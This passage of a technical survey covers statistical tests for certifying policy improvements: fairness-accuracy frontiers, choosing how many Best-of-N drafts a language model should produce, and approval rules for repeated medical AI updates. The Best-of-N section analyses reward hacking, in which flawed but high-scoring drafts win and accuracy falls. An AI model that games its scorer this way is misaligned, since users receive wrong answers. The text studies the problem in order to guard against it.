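When they measured accuracy by costs, the test did not reject the null hypothesis, which is unsurprising because the original algorithm was built to predict costs. The outcome of a legal challenge may therefore depend on how accuracy is defined, and statistics cannot settle that choice. A hospital could argue that controlling costs is its legitimate need, and on that definition the test provides no evidence of a better alternative. A challenger would reply that the programme exists to help sick people, so health is the right measure.

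### Estimating the whole frontier

The split test can detect an improvement only if the training method finds one. Liu and Molinari instead estimate what every possible algorithm could achieve. They describe each algorithm by its average loss in each group, the pair (e_r, e_b), and measure unfairness by the gap |e_r − e_b|. An achievable pair is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other achievable pair is at least as good on both losses and the gap, and better on at least one of them. If the baseline is not on the frontier, some other algorithm improves on it in this sense.

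The method relies on the achievable pairs forming a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They do because an algorithm may randomise. Flipping a coin between algorithms with losses (20%, 14%) and (16%, 16%) gives (18%, 15%). A convex set is fully determined by its support function, which records how far the set extends in each direction q:

h(q) = sup over achievable pairs of q_r · e_r + q_b · e_b

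When q_r and q_b are negative, this finds the lowest weighted loss. For given weights, the best algorithm assigns each kind of person the decision with the lower expected weighted loss, so the analyst doesn't need to search over algorithms. The analyst does have to estimate those expected losses from the data.

If a baseline has losses of 20% and 14%, a pair of losses is at least as good when e_r is at most 20%, e_b is at most 14% and the gap between them is at most 6 points. These pairs also form a convex region. If the achievable set touches this region only at its edge, a straight line separates the two, and no improvement exists. The test checks for evidence against every such line.

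This approach removes the risk of missing an improvement because of a poor candidate, but it needs more assumptions. One is that few people are near the point where both decisions have equal expected loss, since small estimation errors there would change the chosen decision. In the 2024 draft, characteristics with only a few possible values, such as age bands, need a little random noise to meet this condition. Constraints on the algorithm can also cause difficulty, because requiring a simple scorecard, for example, can make the achievable set non-convex. The split test accepts any constraint. Liu and Molinari also derive their limits for one fixed distribution. A later version, Molinari and Liu (2025), estimates the frontier with debiased machine learning, the family of methods behind CSPI's estimator.

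### Outcomes that nobody observed

Both approaches assume that the data include every person's outcome. But a lender does not see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court does not see whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the frontier method to data with such missing outcomes. It also allows different loss functions for accuracy and fairness, as the split test does.

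Inverse-propensity weighting can correct for missing outcomes if everyone has some chance of being observed and, among people with the same characteristics, that chance is unrelated to the outcome. The authors also consider what can be concluded from the data without assuming anything about who is observed. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between the groups' approval rates.

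Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 90% of applicants with a certain credit record, and 80% of those applicants defaulted. The default rate for all such applicants is then between 72% and 82%, whatever happened to the rest, so rejecting them is the more accurate decision. If the lender knew only half the outcomes, and 80% of those were defaults, the range would be 40% to 90%, and the better decision would be unclear.

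A frontier test is harder, because the missing outcomes affect the losses of the baseline and of every alternative. Bounding these losses separately could assume contradictory values for the same missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues use the same values for both. When no possible set of missing outcomes would put the baseline on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, under every possibility. This is stronger than showing that each possibility has its own better algorithm, because a regulator could recommend the alternative without knowing which possibility is true. The October 2026 draft has no empirical application yet.

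### What a regulator may conclude

A rejection is evidence that the permitted class contains a policy that is fairer and more accurate, on the chosen measures, for the population in the data. It does not show whether the organisation intended to discriminate, or whether the alternative meets needs that the accuracy utility does not measure, such as low running costs or simple explanations for patients.

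A rejection based on the median also does not identify which candidate to adopt, so a regulator who wants the hospital to switch must test the particular replacement. One option is to accept a candidate only if its own p-value is below γ/K, which keeps the probability of accepting any non-improvement within γ. With seven splits and γ = 5%, that limit is 0.007. In the hospital data, the median p-value is 0.0001, so at least four of the seven candidates would qualify.

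A failure to reject is much less informative, because there may be no improvement, the training method may have missed one, or the test set may have been too small to confirm it. The smaller group often determines which improvements are detectable. Suppose a candidate changes 5% of decisions and the test set contains 5,000 people from one group and 500 from the other. To have a 50% chance of passing a group's accuracy condition at the halved threshold, the candidate needs a true gain of 0.6 percentage points in the larger group but 2 points in the smaller one.

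Because the challenger has to show that an alternative exists, an inconclusive test favours the organisation. This advantage is larger when the organisation holds few records on the group that complains. A regulator can partly correct for it by asking how large an improvement the test could have detected. If the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 2 points but did not, that is some evidence against gains of that size, though only for the kinds of algorithm that the training method can produce.

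## Choosing how many answers a language model drafts

A company that uses another firm's language model through an API, which returns answers but gives no access to the model's inner workings, cannot retrain the model. It can still use Best-of-N sampling, in which the language model independently drafts N answers to a prompt, a separate scoring model rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that adapts a third-party in-car assistant using customer feedback.

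Each value of N gives a different policy, because N changes how likely each possible answer is to reach the user. The baseline policy is N = 1, which sends the only draft whatever its score.

### Why more drafts can make answers worse

The score is only a stand-in for the quality the company cares about. Suppose an assistant answers factual questions and writes three kinds of drafts.

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Score | Chance of being correct |
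|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 48% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Strong | 48% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Persuasive but flawed | 4% | 0.9 | 15% |

Flawed drafts are rare, but one wins whenever it appears. The share of correct answers is

V(N) = 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.96^N − 0.20 × 0.48^N

where 0.96^N is the chance that no draft is flawed and 0.48^N the chance that all are weak.

| Drafts | Average score of the chosen answer | Correct |
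|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 49% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 20% |

A second draft helps because a strong draft often replaces a weak one. With 16 drafts, there is a 48% chance that at least one is flawed. The average score rises with each added draft, so the company cannot use the scores to find the best number of drafts.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar rise and decline when they used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human judgement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general reason for this pattern. Drafting more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also makes scoring errors matter more. Best-of-N can make a rare draft up to N times as likely to reach the user, so if the scores have a mean squared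 error of ε² over ordinary drafts, the mean squared error over chosen answers can be as high as Nε².

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers every relationship between score and quality. Its conclusion is right when quality rises and then falls with the score, as in the example, but it can fail for other patterns. Suppose one in a thousand drafts in the example changed from flawed to correct and had the highest score. The share of correct answers would rise to 70% with two drafts, fall to 25% with 64 and reach 89% with 2,000. A decline at one N therefore doesn't prove that every larger N is worse.

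Training the scoring model on more data helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained scoring models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers. The largest gain Best-of-N could achieve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further increase needed many times more data.

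### Measuring policy value from one answer per prompt

Schweisthal and colleagues define policy value as the average reward over prompts and answers. The reward is whatever the company records as success, such as a completed task, a user's preference or a click. The score decides which draft the user sees but does not count towards the value.

The company has a log of n prompts, each with one answer from the language model and that answer's reward. Inverse-propensity weighting would need the probability of each answer under Best-of-N divided by its probability under the baseline, and an API usually reveals neither. The ratio, however, depends only on the answer's rank. If a logged answer outscores a share F of the model's drafts, and there are no ties, Best-of-N makes it

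N × F^(N−1)

times as likely. The answer can be any of the N drafts, and each of the other N − 1 must score lower. With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of drafts has a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.06.

To estimate the rank, the company requests extra drafts for each logged prompt. These drafts need scores but no rewards. Schweisthal and colleagues use the share of all possible sets of N − 1 extra drafts in which the logged answer beats every draft. This share is right on average with any pool of at least N − 1 extra drafts, whereas raising an estimate of F to the power N − 1 would give a biased weight. The same pool can be used for every N. A method by Khalaf and colleagues also tunes N, but it needs the true reward of every sampled answer and does not measure the uncertainty of the result.

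The full estimator, BoN-DR, is doubly robust, like the one in CSPI. Its weights are right on average, so a poor model for predicting rewards makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Large N is still hard to evaluate because most logged answers get almost no weight. In the experiments, 3,973 logged answers were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones at N = 256.

### The Safe Improvement rule

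The company fixes a finite grid of options in advance, such as N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. The Safe Improvement rule then has four steps:

1. For each N above 1, calculate every record's contribution to the value of Best-of-N minus its contribution to the value of the baseline. The average of these differences is the estimated gain.
2. Multiply each record's deviation from that average by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and add up the results for each N. Divide each sum by its standard error and note the largest. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take as the multiplier the number that a share γ of these maxima exceed.
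3. Subtract the multiplier times the standard error from each estimated gain to get simultaneous lower confidence bounds.
4. Select the N with the highest bound if that bound is above zero. Otherwise keep N = 1.

Step 2 is the multiplier bootstrap, which serves the same purpose as the sup-t simulation in CSPI-MT. The rule can choose N without splitting the data, provided the scoring and prediction models come from separate data.

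Schweisthal and colleagues compare it with Value Maximisation, the greedy rule applied to the number of drafts, which selects the N with the highest estimated value.

### What Theorem 5.2 guarantees

The theorem has two conditions. The estimates must be asymptotically valid "uniformly over the finite candidate grid", and the variances of the estimated gains must be bounded away from zero. It then makes two claims about the selected number of drafts, N̂. One is that harm is unlikely:

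Pr[ V(N̂) ≥ V(1) ] ≥ 1 − γ − o(1)

Here o(1) shrinks to zero as the log grows. The other claim is consistency, meaning that V(N̂) converges in probability to the highest value on the grid. The multiplier times the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each bound approaches the true gain and the rule becomes less conservative.

"Uniformly" refers to the values of N, not to a class of distributions, and it adds very little because the grid is finite. The proof applies the ordinary central limit theorem to one fixed distribution of prompts, answers and rewards, and the o(1) term may shrink at a different speed for each distribution. The guarantee is therefore pointwise and weaker than Definition 3, in which Cho and colleagues take the supremum over distributions before the limit.

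Schweisthal and colleagues prove the same consistency result for Value Maximisation. Value Maximisation also satisfies the no-harm claim, even with γ = 0, as the greedy rule does on any finite list. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the safe rule.

A uniform version, which would give a sample size sufficient for every distribution in the class, can probably be proved. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, bound the error of the normal approximation using only limits on the variances and on how extreme the terms can be. If rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, no record's contribution can be much larger than N. The main further requirement would be a minimum variance that holds for all distributions in the class. But the limit on extreme terms loosens as N grows, so the sample needed for an error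 rate near γ could be very large when the grid includes N = 256.

### Experiments on invented and real answers

Schweisthal and colleagues first simulated a model in which 4% of drafts were poor but had inflated scores. They ran the simulation 300 times, with 4,096 logged answers in each run. The best number of drafts, N = 8, raised the success rate by 7.1 percentage points, while always using 256 drafts lowered it by 38.8 points. Value Maximisation gained 6.9 points on average and Safe Improvement 6.7, and neither ever chose a harmful N. Safe Improvement's caution therefore reduced the average gain only slightly, but these runs do not show that it was needed.

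The harder test used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which an answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result is exactly right and 0 otherwise. It covered three small language models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B) and two scoring models (OASST and Skywork for short). Each of 100 runs revealed the reward of one stored answer to each of 3,973 problems, then tested the selected N on 1,319 other problems. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points for BoN-DR with γ = 5%.

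| Scoring and language model | Always 256 drafts: gain | Value Maximisation: gain | Error rate | Safe Improvement: gain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | 4.23 | 4.51 | 0% | 3.98 | 0% |
| OASST, Llama | −0.51 | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.50 | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Skywork, Gemma | 23.71 | 22.91 | 0% | 20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork, Llama | 15.92 | 15.07 | 0% | 14.12 | 0% |
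| Skywork, Qwen | 3.11 | 2.91 | 0% | 2.23 | 0% |

With Qwen and OASST, the baseline was the best option on the grid. Value Maximisation satisfies the theorem's no-harm claim, yet it chose a worse N in 73% of runs. Safe Improvement cut that to 14%, still well above the 5% limit. If the true rate were 5%, a result of 14% would be unlikely in 100 runs.

The bounds fail mainly at large N. For Qwen with OASST, BoN-DR's 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time at N = 256. The average loss per error was about 1.4 points, close to the loss from always using 256 drafts, which suggests that most errors were choices of a very large N. Adding N = 512 to the grid raised the error rate to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Llama.

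A likely cause is that BoN-DR can have rare, large negative terms, which many samples don't include. When most high-scoring answers are correct, a rare wrong one with a weight of 200 produces such a term. The large terms in plain inverse-propensity weighting are all positive, which makes its bounds more cautious. With that estimator, Safe Improvement's error rate was 1% for Qwen and 0% for Llama, but it also missed more improvements. For Qwen with Skywork, it gained 0.38 points, compared with 2.23 with BoN-DR.

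A company with a few thousand logged answers could reasonably leave the largest values of N off the grid, because its estimates for them would be so imprecise. For Gemma with OASST, the standard error at N = 256 was about nine percentage points. With a multiplier of 2, the company would need about 1.4 million logged answers to have a 50% chance of confirming a true gain of one point.

The error rates are approximate. Every run used the same 3,973 problems and changed only which answers had their rewards revealed, so the rates leave out the variation from drawing different problems. For Llama with OASST, the differences in accuracy were also so small that 1,319 test problems may be too few to determine which values of N are truly harmful.

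### What the guarantee leaves out

The policy value is an average over prompts like those in the log. Suppose 16 drafts improve the in-car assistant's success rate by 3 points on navigation requests but lower it by 5 points on questions about warning lights. If 80% of prompts concern navigation, the average gain is 1.4 points. If that share falls to 50%, the same policy lowers the average success rate by 1 point. The gain can also disappear if the provider updates the language model, because the logged answers came from the old model. If only some customers leave feedback, the log represents only them.

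Even with unchanged prompts, drivers who ask about warning lights are worse off under the new policy, because one N applies to every prompt.

Errors in the recorded reward also affect the guarantee. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found widespread label errors in popular benchmarks. If errors flip 5% of rewards at random, every gain shrinks by a tenth but keeps its sign. Systematic errors are worse. If users click on confident answers whether or not they are true, Safe Improvement may correctly certify a gain in clicks while accuracy falls.

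The company can instead use the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. Sriraman and Block (2026) prefer this measure in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, but find that Best-of-N can still exploit scoring errors under it. Schweisthal and colleagues extend their estimator to the win rate.

Policy value also doesn't include the computation used for drafting, and 256 drafts need about 256 times as much as one. If the company can express computation in the same units as the reward, it can require the lower bound for each N to exceed the extra computation, rather than zero.

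## Repeated updates: AI software in medicine

Definition 3 limits the error rate of a single decision. Makers of medical software may face many decisions, because they can retrain the software whenever new patient data arrive. Suppose a company proposes 20 updates, each barely worse than the version in use, and tests each one on new records with γ = 5%. As with 20 candidates tested at once, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. On average the company adopts one bad update, even though each test meets the 5% limit.

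A Bonferroni correction restores a total limit of 5% by limiting each of the 20 tests to an error rate of 0.25%. But the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.645 to 2.81, so an update with a true gain of 2.5 standard errors passes 38% of the time instead of 80%. Returning to 80% would require more than twice as many records per test.

If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the error rates have to keep shrinking so that their sum stays below 5%. A company that uses half of what remains of the 5% on each update would test the tenth at an error rate of about 0.005%, and an update with the same gain would pass only 8% of the time.

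The error in the normal approximation also adds up. With 10,000 records and outcomes as well behaved as coin flips (ρ = 1), the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the extra error at 0.48 percentage points per test. Over 20 tests the bound grows to 9.6 points, so the company could guarantee only that the total error rate is at most 14.6%. For a fixed number of updates, this excess shrinks to zero as the samples grow, provided each test is valid uniformly over the candidates that earlier data might have produced.

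### Decline without any errors

Software can also get worse over repeated updates even when every test result is correct. ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist, caught 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and did not flag 89% of clear scans (its specificity). An update often improves one measure and worsens the other, so a regulator might accept an update if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one improves.

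Suppose each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the two measures take turns.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% |
| After 1 update | 84.5% | 90.25% |
| After 2 updates | 85.75% | 87.75% |
| After 10 updates | 80.75% | 82.75% |
| After 20 updates | 74.5% | 76.5% |

Each update is an acceptable replacement for the version before it, and unlimited data would not change any of the decisions. Yet after two updates the software is worse than the original on both measures. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. It can happen only if the acceptance rule includes a margin for small losses. Under Definition 3, choosing a candidate with any loss in value is an error, so a series of correct decisions can never lower the policy value.

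### Counting bad approvals

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared six rules for approving updates. They assumed that the manufacturer may propose any change, including harmful ones, and may adapt its proposals to earlier results.

| Rule | When it approves an update |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Never |
| Blind | Always |
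| Baseline | It passes a 5% test against the original version |
| Reset | It passes a 5% test against the latest approved version |
| BAC | It passes tests against every approved version, with a limit on the number of bad approvals |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements loosen the limit |

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is not an acceptable replacement for every version approved before it, so the second update in the ContaCT example would be bad. The count is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of W periods. It is at least as large as the probability of one or more bad approvals, so a limit on the count also limits that probability. (The printed formula also counts every period in which the software stays the same, because no version is better than itself. The simulation results leave such periods out.)

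The BAC rule works as follows:

1. Give each new version an error allowance and test it on data collected after its proposal. The test may look at the growing data several times, and it spreads the allowance over those looks.
2. Compare the version with the approved ones from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. These comparisons can share one allowance, because a bad version can get through only by passing the first comparison it should fail.
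3. Keep the sum of the allowances in the window below the limit. When a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available again.

The simulations use a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods, so equal allowances would be about 1.3% per version. The limit applies to each window, not to the life of the product, so over 200 periods it permits between two and three bad approvals on average. An infinite window would give a total limit, but the rule would never recover any allowance and would eventually stop approving updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

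### The share of adoptions that are bad

As with the 100 services that each tested one candidate, a low error rate does not mean that most adopted updates are good. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 proposed updates, of which 900 are barely worse than the current software and 100 are better. Each test has γ = 5% and detects a better update half the time. About 45 of the worse updates and 50 of the better ones pass.

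| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a given worse update passes | 5% |
| Chance that at least one worse update passes | almost 100% |
| Share of adopted updates that are worse | 45 / 95 = 47% |

The tolerated error rate is the share of bad proposals that are adopted. The 47% is the share of adoptions that are bad, so it also depends on how many proposals are good, which a regulator seldom knows.

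A stricter test reduces the share of worse updates among those that pass, but it also rejects more of the better ones. To get the share down to 10% in this example, the regulator would have to lower the error rate to about 0.08%, and only about 7 of the 100 better updates would pass. More data works much better. With four times as many records per test and an error rate of 1%, about 9 worse updates and 83 better ones would pass.

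The BABR rule ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") limits a quantity close to this share:

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has also tested better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. A manufacturer that keeps producing benchmarks can have more bad approvals in total, and its later updates face easier tests. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. The rule also limits a second ratio, for versions wrongly declared benchmarks.

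### How the rules performed

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one of the four settings, the proposals followed the same pattern as the ContaCT example. In another, they improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and recovered. In the other two, they mostly improved. In one of these, the manufacturer retrained a model on more data, and in the other, each proposal was four points better than the approved version. The table shows sensitivity, and specificity followed a similar pattern.

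| Rule | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | More data, average over time | Large gains, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

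Reset led to bio-creep in the first setting, where it approved about nine updates and performance fell by seven points. Baseline avoided that decline but did badly when the proposals got better and then worse. Once the software had improved on its weak first version, almost any later proposal could beat that version, so Baseline kept approving proposals as they got worse. In its worst window, it made 6.3 bad approvals on average.

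BAC and BABR worked in both settings, but they slowed improvement. Feng and colleagues conclude that these rules did not substantially reduce the ability to approve good updates, which is fair in comparison with Reset. But when the manufacturer retrained on more data, BAC's average sensitivity was almost ten points lower than that of approving everything. Both rules ended with a sensitivity above 95%, so the loss came from delay, during which patients would have had the weaker software.

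BAC's highest count in any of these settings was 0.02, or one bad approval in 50 runs. That is far below the limit of 0.2, which suggests that the rule is stricter than necessary.

### When the patients change

The proofs for BAC and BABR assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. In this simulation, BAC approved updates that looked good only temporarily, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

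*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore limits the average loss over time instead of the number of bad approvals. The method runs many approval strategies side by side, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software may also abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss δ. If the population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next, the average expected loss is at most δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. For example, if losses range from 0 to 1, δ = 0.20 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.25.

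The method can still approve a harmful update, but the update does little damage if the method soon moves weight away from it. The guarantee also has a trivial solution, since software that always abstains has a loss of exactly δ. It requires knowing the true answer for every monitored patient, so Feng excludes software that predicts treatment effects.

### HCPI in rounds

Daedalus, the incremental version of HCPI, also makes a series of decisions. In each round it runs the approved policy with the highest estimated value and adds the new trajectories to a training set and a test set. It then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. The candidate joins the approved policies if it passes and has a higher estimated value than all of them.

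With the concentration bound, the error rate in each round is at most γ. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most min(1, 2γ). *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to min(1, kγ). For 20 rounds at γ = 5%, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

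Independent rounds would give 64%, but these rounds share data. The training set carries over, so if some early trajectories happen to make a poor policy look good, the search may keep proposing similar policies. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm empties the test set only after it approves a policy, so consecutive failed tests also share test trajectories. Such dependence can raise or lower the chance of at least one error. With two rounds that each have a 5% chance of error, that chance is 5% if errors always occur together, 9.75% if they are independent and 10% if they never occur together.

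Thomas leaves open whether the formula for independent rounds, 1 − (1 − γ)^k, still holds when rounds share training data. It does if every round uses only new test trajectories. Each round's candidate is then fixed before its test data arrive, so the chance of an error in that round is at most γ, whatever happened earlier. The chance of no error in k rounds is therefore at least (1 − γ)^k. This argument fails when rounds share test data, because the earlier results depend on trajectories that the algorithm uses again in the next test.

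Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set, because larger test sets give tighter bounds and they expect the bias from reuse to be small. All the low error rates they reported for the incremental version came from Daedalus2, but even its per-round guarantee is unproven after the first change of policy. Daedalus2 learned faster than the batch algorithm because better policies collect more useful data. With 200 trajectories in the mountain-car problem, it reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, while the batch algorithm reached about 0.6.

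v₀ stayed at the first policy's estimated value. Like the Baseline rule, the test therefore guards against falling below the starting point but not against losing later gains.

Developers of medical AI may also want to reuse test data, because labels can be expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes a method that tells the developer only whether each update passed. The developer's possible reactions then form a tree with two branches after every test. Three rounds involve at most seven possible tests (1 + 2 + 4), and correcting for all seven is valid however the developer reacts. Twenty rounds involve over a million, so dividing γ equally among them would make detecting an improvement very unlikely. The paper instead uses graphical testing procedures, in which an approved update's share of γ passes to later tests.

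### The FDA's guidance on planned changes

In the United States, a significant change to medical software normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further review.

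The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency issued a new final edition in August 2025, and its page for that edition lists the same three components. The recommendations are not binding.

The 2024 recommendations on performance evaluation and statistical analysis do not set an error rate for a single update or for a series. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria and statistical tests, and the FDA reviews them. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. If the cause is unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may repeat the test, which gives a bad update another chance to pass.

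Several recommendations address the problems that Feng and colleagues studied. The FDA advises manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. This combines the Baseline and Reset rules. In one of its examples, a patient monitor may lose some sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms, but the allowed loss is measured from the original device, so small losses cannot add up to more than that limit. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will prevent bias if they reuse test data.

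Software can still lose most of an earlier improvement when each update is compared with both the original and the latest version. Suppose software starts at 80% on both measures, improves to 88%, and then goes through ten updates like those in the ContaCT example. It ends at 81.75%, even though every update was acceptable compared with the latest version and better than the original. The BAC rule compares each update with every approved version, so it would probably stop the decline at the second of these ten updates.

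RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

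The existing approach would allow a limit on the whole series of updates, because the FDA already recommends that plans include the expected frequency of updates. Monthly updates for five years would mean 60 tests. If each test used γ = 5%, the tests were independent, and every update was barely worse than the baseline, the manufacturer would adopt three bad updates on average and at least one with 95% probability. Keeping the total risk to 5% would raise the multiplier on the standard error to about 3.14.
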